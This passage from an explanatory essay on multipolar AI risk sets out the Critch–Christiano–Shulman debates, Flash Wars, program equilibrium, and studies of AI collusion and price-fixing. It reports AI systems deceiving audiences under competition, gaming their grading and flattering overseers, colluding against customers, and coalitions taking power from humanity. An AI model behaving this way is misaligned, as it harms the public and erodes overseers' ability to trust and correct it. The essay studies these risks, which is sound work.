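So the dispute depends on how large the competitive advantage is. If looking after people reduces growth by a few percent, the process is too slow to matter much, and ordinary taxes could make up the difference. If human check-ins halve a company's growth, the company soon becomes insignificant. The last row shows roughly what would happen to people who saved a quarter of their income, which Christiano gave as the current global rate, while machines saved nearly all of theirs.

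People with a small share aren't necessarily poor, and even in the last row they end up ten times richer than they began. They would be in danger if machines bid up the price of land and energy faster than people's wealth grew, or took resources without paying. Christiano thought this kind of competition would do most of its harm through war and insecure property rights, so he thought the discussion should be about treaties to prevent both.

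Large differences in growth do occur. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent of world output, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. But we can't infer from Britain's example how much a country or company gains by giving up human control, which is the advantage Critch's argument depends on.

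Critch tried to explain that advantage by imagining two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares only about efficiency and power develops inside one of them. The subculture makes that culture more productive, and the other culture copies it to keep up. Each step is too small to alarm regulators. Christiano asked why the subculture would pull ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can invest too. Critch answered in part that systems devoted to production would cooperate unusually well with one another, but Christiano doubted that too.

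Neither Critch nor Christiano measured how much of a disadvantage check-ins would be to a company. Christiano had suggested that it could be large, because a company devoted to making widgets might be easier to build than one its shareholders still control. In that case, better alignment would directly shrink the disadvantage. Critch granted that boards would be less tempted to cut corners if alignment were easier.

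### Could the great powers make a deal?

Shulman joined the discussion to argue that a handful of governments could force a slowdown and still stay ahead of everyone else, if their AI advisers were honest. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion, and AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that an unregulated race would kill everyone, including the leaders themselves.

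Shulman thought this would be more like avoiding nuclear war than agreeing on climate policy, because the leaders would be saving their own lives. He conceded that it might fail if AI let tiny companies or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them. Another commenter suggested honest advisers might still be bad at military bargaining, and leaders might trust them too much. Shulman replied that an AI system powerful enough to run a war should be reasonably good at forecasting one.

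In 2021, Critch asked Shulman for a probability and gave his own. He put at least 10 percent on two or more cultures each gradually giving up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about 3 percent on a takeover by a single power. Shulman gave no number. He said the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but probably wouldn't, and that reasonably good single/single alignment would remove most of the danger. Critch's 2024 forecast for the slow replacement of humanity was much higher, at 50 percent, although his 2021 figure of 10 percent was only a lower bound.

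Events in 2026 fit parts of both views. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. These leaders saw the danger and said so, as Shulman's argument requires. But they also behaved much like Critch's boards, each of which wants everyone to slow down and keeps going in the meantime.

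They also ran into antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. Critch had cited it in 2021 when explaining why boards might fail to bargain or never begin. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down was itself an unlawful agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Even without a ruling, the threat of a lawsuit can discourage companies from talking.

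A law that binds every company would avoid this problem. Amodei proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would let the government block risky training and would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next. The wait would serve as a compulsory check-in, so no company would lose ground to its American rivals by pausing. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". None of this tests Shulman's main claim, which is about what governments would do with honest AI advisers much more capable than people.

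### Competition can make a model less honest

The boards in Critch's scenario knowingly accept a less aligned company to keep up. Competition can also change the AI system itself, as El and Zou found in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and had other AI models play the customers, voters and users who chose between competing versions. They then trained the writing models on the winning versions.

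In the headline results, sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14 percent. Vote share rose by 4.9 percent and disinformation by 22.3 percent. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 percent and disinformation by 188.6 percent. The models became less truthful even though they were instructed to stick to the facts.

This supports Critch's claim that competition can erode alignment without anyone intending it. But it is also the failure Christiano described in the first part of his 2019 account, since the training rewarded the audience's approval, which is easy to measure, rather than how well informed the audience was. The models were small and the audiences simulated, and a large percentage rise can start from a low base. The experiment also can't show how much a real company would lose by staying honest.

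Christiano has since become much more alarmed. In November 2026 he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. If so, restoring the boards' check-ins would give less protection than Critch's story implies, because models that game their grading could also learn to tell board members what they want to hear.

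## When AI systems cooperate badly, and when they cooperate well

AI systems that deal with one another could endanger people by cooperating too little or too well. Critch and Krueger raise both possibilities in ARCHES when they discuss single/multi delegation, in which one person or institution uses many systems. If the systems coordinate poorly, they could produce dangerous waste or use too much energy, even if they all serve the same owner. Systems that coordinate unexpectedly well might be able to bargain as a group with governments or powerful companies.

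Both dangers also arise among systems with different owners. A war between AI systems could make the Earth unsurvivable, and a coalition of them could take power from humanity. Critch and Krueger want researchers to learn to recognise such relationships early, so that developers can recall systems that are becoming violent. If the relationships prove too complicated to make safe, researchers could recommend that humanity build at most one very powerful system, or none. If the relationships prove manageable, the systems might keep one another in check.

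### Flash wars

Critch's main example of bad cooperation is the Flash War, a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In version 1a, each country sets its system to answer any apparent attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. Country A's system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In version 1b, people monitor the system and have public orders to retaliate in the same way. The system malfunctions and misinforms them, and everyone dies.

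Even with people in the loop, each country still tries to prevent an attack by threatening to destroy the attacker, and this works only if the other side believes that the people on duty would obey. Those people also depend on the machine for their information.

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. But suppose there is one serious false alarm a year, and the officers on duty have a 99 percent chance of recognising each one. The chance that they recognise all of them for fifty years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, which leaves a 39 percent chance of war. Better detectors would lower that figure, but Critch argues that distrust between the countries and the lack of any way to calm a crisis would also be causes of such a war.

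A slower war would give peacemakers more time, but Critch thinks it could also end in extinction. Each side might reluctantly build more and more lethal robots until nobody was left.

In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Even if both countries keep to the agreement, it would only turn version 1a into version 1b.

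The commenter who warned Shulman that leaders might trust their AI advisers too much described a Flash War in which nothing malfunctions. Two governments' AI advisers honestly recommend hair-trigger threats as the best way to keep the peace. The leaders agree, something sets off the threats, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to stop it. Shulman expected capable systems to forecast such a war, and he thought leaders were unlikely to hand so much control to systems that couldn't forecast it.

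But the commenter replied that leaders who had seen an AI system outperform people in many fields might assume it was also better at military bargaining, and that competition might push them to deploy it before checking whether it was. Once a war had begun, they might fear that taking back control would put them at a disadvantage.

Shulman's argument applies best to wars that nobody foresees. But two governments could receive an accurate forecast of a 1 percent yearly risk of war and still keep their threats in place, because each would feel less safe if it alone gave them up.

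### Programs that can read each other's code

The countries in the Flash War rely on threats partly because neither can be sure what the other will do. Computer programs might face less uncertainty, because one program can read another's code. Critch and Krueger draw on program equilibrium, an idea that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Two players each submit a program to play a game on their behalf, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player would gain by replacing their own program after seeing the other's.

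In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two companies get 3 points each if both keep their human check-ins and 1 each if both drop them. If only one drops them, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose each company submits a program that keeps its check-ins if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise drops them. The programs match, so each company gets 3. If Company A switches to a different program, Company B's program drops its check-ins, so A gets at most 1. Neither company gains by switching, even if they play only once.

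But a single extra space in one company's code would end the cooperation. A more flexible program looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will keep its check-ins, and keeps its own only if it finds one. When two such programs meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, so if they tried to decide by simulating each other, they would never finish.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, offers a solution. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs keep their check-ins.

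1. Suppose S has a proof. Then each program can find a proof that the other will keep its check-ins.
2. Each program therefore keeps its own check-ins, which makes S true.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true, and anyone can prove this from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof. Both programs find it and keep their check-ins.

Real programs can't search forever, so in 2019 Critch proved a version of the theorem for programs with limited computing resources. These programs are also hard to exploit. If Company A submits a program that always drops its check-ins, B's program finds no proof that A will keep them, so it drops its own and gets 1 rather than 0. B's program keeps its check-ins only when A's does too, so A can never get the 5 points.

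Two programs that always drop their check-ins are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Proving anything useful about a large neural network is far harder than proving something about a few lines of logic. A company would also need to know that the code it had read was the code its rival was running.

### Where this leaves people

Nobody can read a person's mind the way a program can read code. Critch and Krueger worry that machines able to prove their trustworthiness to one another would choose to deal with one another rather than with people, who are also slower and may make worse decisions. So research on cooperation between transparent programs could do harm if it helps AI systems coordinate before anyone has found ways to include people.

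ARCHES uses the story of Alice to illustrate how people can be displaced. Alice runs a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire specialists to raise their search rankings. Alice hires a firm to design her blog's layout, and later lets the firm choose the headlines. Eventually the firm writes every post.

Critch and Krueger want researchers to look for "human-compatible equilibria", roles in which there is little or no incentive to replace a person with an AI system. One approach is to write a program that predicts a person's choices very well and check whether that program and an AI system are in program equilibrium. If they are, the AI system has some reason to trust the person.

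This addresses trust, but doesn't make people faster or better at their jobs. An accurate model of a person could also help someone manipulate them. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch warned that understanding human decisions extremely well might give advertisers an unreasonable degree of control over public opinion.

In version 1d of the Production Web, one of the three factory-building organisations starts to outgrow the others. To avoid a conflict, they agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors, and each fortifies its own. The agreement prevents a war between rivals that don't trust one another, but people have no say in it and still die out.

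### Restraint and price-fixing

Whether cooperation between AI systems helps outsiders depends on what the systems agree to do. Suppose AI systems run two rival companies. In one case they can agree to limit pollution that harms both companies, and in another they can agree to keep prices high. The numbers below, invented for illustration, show the payoff to each company, followed by the effect on everyone else.

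| | Companies don't cooperate | Companies cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting pollution | 1, 1, −6 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Fixing prices | 1, 1, 6 | 3, 3, 0 |

Each company gains 2 points from either agreement. Everyone else gains 6 points when the companies limit pollution and loses 6 when they fix prices. An AI system that is very good at reaching agreements for its owner, and has no other goal, will try to reach both.

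Language models can already keep prices high without an explicit agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market for 300 rounds. The agents couldn't talk to each other and had no instructions to collude, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. When told that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales, the agents set lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

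In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado tested whether language models cooperate. In one game, each player started with 100 points and could keep them or put them into a shared pool. Points in the pool were doubled and split equally among all the players. GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed 20 percent of the time.

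So GPT-4 agents cooperated at their customers' expense, while o1 mostly refused to cooperate with its own group. Simple self-interest could produce both results. In the market, an agent that cut its price could expect its rival to do the same in later rounds, so keeping prices high was more profitable. In a single round of the pool game, an agent did better by keeping its points. These models are old, and current ones may behave differently. But the results give little reason to expect that better reasoning alone will make AI systems cooperate in ways that help everyone.

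### Are simple goals easier to agree on?

Critch expects automated companies to bargain successfully over simple goals, such as producing more, and to fail over complex ones, such as protecting human values. This would explain why companies that can negotiate many other deals never reach one that keeps people alive.

Part of the argument comes from Wei Dai (2019), whose *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* discusses what limits the size of companies. Large companies can spread their costs over more sales, but their employees have their own interests. Managers have to monitor them, and employees hide problems or compete for status. The resulting costs grow faster than the workforce, so companies eventually stop growing. If all the workers were AI systems that wanted what the chief executive wanted, most of these costs would disappear. Dai thought some countries might put their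 whole economy under the control of copies of one AI system and outcompete countries that refused.

Critch applied this idea to the Production Web. The parts of each country or company that specialise in production would cooperate with their counterparts elsewhere better than the people they serve would.

Christiano asked why companies would share their know-how. In his example of American and Chinese widget makers, an American company that gave its know-how to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold it, so competition would discourage sharing. Selling the know-how for as much as possible would also benefit the United States. Dai's argument is about systems that share a goal, whereas companies in the Production Web compete for profit. To share anything, they would have to solve the same bargaining problem as everyone else.

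Critch answered that automated companies would negotiate faster and more creatively, so two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both benefited. Suppose, for example, that a steelmaker and a carmaker each have a monopoly, the steel in each car costs 2 to make, and there are no other costs. At a price of p, customers buy 10 − p cars.

- If each company sets its own price to maximise its own profit, the steelmaker charges 6 for the steel and the carmaker charges 8 for the car. They sell 2 cars. The steelmaker earns 8 and the carmaker earns 4, or 12 in total.
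- If they maximise their joint profit, the carmaker charges 6. They sell 4 cars and earn 16 in total.

They can split the extra 4 so that both are better off, and their customers pay less too. So Critch is right that companies seeking only profit can have good reasons to cooperate. But companies whose owners care about people could make the same deal. Christiano wanted to know whether companies indifferent to people would be better at making it, and the example doesn't show that they would.

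Critch also argued that competition would favour the fastest and simplest parts of each company, which would care less about human survival than the company as a whole would. Each of their decisions would look good for the company, so they would gradually take it over. Christiano agreed that such systems would have an advantage once others were copying them, but still didn't see why they would get ahead in the first place. At the end of the exchange, Critch planned to write a new post to clear up the main confusions.

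The number of parties may matter more than how simple the goal is. Two companies can settle a steel contract by themselves, but a limit on pollution needs the support of nearly everyone who could break it. Agreements are also easier to enforce when each party can measure whether the others have kept their word, and tonnes of steel are much easier to measure than something like human dignity.

Human survival is easier to measure than human values. A contract to "protect human values" would be too vague to work, but a contract could limit the loss of oxygen, fresh water and farmland. The Montreal Protocol similarly turned a threat to human health into limits on particular chemicals. So Critch's claim gives a better reason to fear that people will survive but lose much of what they value than that they will die out.

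### Could aligned AI learn to cooperate by itself?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argued that aligned AI systems might solve much of the problem themselves. If each system does what its owner wants, the owner can ask it to design a successor that is better at cooperating. Even an uncooperative system has a reason to change if there is a small chance that others will do the same.

To see why, suppose both companies start with programs that always drop their check-ins, and there is a probability q that Company B has since switched to the program that looks for proofs. If A switches, it still gets 1 point against B's old program, but it gets 3 points instead of 1 against the new one. A gains 2q points on average, so switching is worthwhile however small q is, as long as making the switch loses A fewer than 2q points.

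Kosoy wanted more research on these questions, but thought it plausible that solving single/single alignment would be enough. Shulman also thought that aligned systems could do the technical work on cooperation once they were smart enough. He expected the more important coordination problems to come earlier, among the people developing AI.

Kosoy explains how AI systems could cooperate for the benefit of their owners. Everyone else would be less protected, because the same abilities would help companies fix prices. Critch wrote in 2020 that it was "a terrible idea" to leave future AI systems to answer questions about how groups should make decisions, because people who hadn't worked on those questions themselves would find it harder to tell whether the answers were reasonable.

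### What Critch wants researchers to study

Christiano thought Critch's post implied that "cooperation itself is the problem". Critch denied this. He wrote that "failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem", and that people can solve it only by being good at both cooperation and alignment.

In the 2020 post, Critch scored ten areas of AI research on how much new work in them would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Five of them were:

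| Research area | What it studies | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How to make AI systems' reasoning understandable to people | 8 |
| Accountability | How to hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI systems do | 8 |
| Computational social choice | How algorithms can turn many people's preferences into a group decision | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | How several AI systems learn while interacting | 2 |
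| Preference learning | How AI systems can learn what people want | 1 |

Multi-agent reinforcement learning scored low, even though much of Critch's argument is about interactions between AI systems, because he expected companies to use this research mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. Even work on cooperation could help machines collude without people. He still recommended studying the field because researchers learn from it how hard it is to make groups of AI systems behave well.

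More controversially, Critch argued that alignment research in general does little to prevent extinction, because it lets companies deploy powerful systems sooner and leaves less time to negotiate treaties. This objection is serious only if companies would otherwise wait to deploy. If they would deploy badly aligned systems anyway, alignment research makes those systems safer without much reducing the time for negotiation.

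Critch thought technical researchers could help most by showing that a rule is feasible before governments try to impose it. If the methods needed to comply are ten years away, companies can call the rule unreasonable, which is harder once the methods exist. He compared AI companies with drug companies, which need certification to develop synthetic viruses and must let outsiders audit their safety. He wrote that in 2020 there were virtually no such rules for private experiments with dangerous AI.

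Christiano thought improving coordination among existing people and institutions was generally more valuable than working on multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice. Critch agreed that helping people coordinate was valuable, but thought Christiano might be underrating what technical research could contribute. His example was smart contracts, programs that automatically carry out the terms of an agreement, which had already begun to change how people cooperate. The automated organisations in version 1d also use smart contracts.
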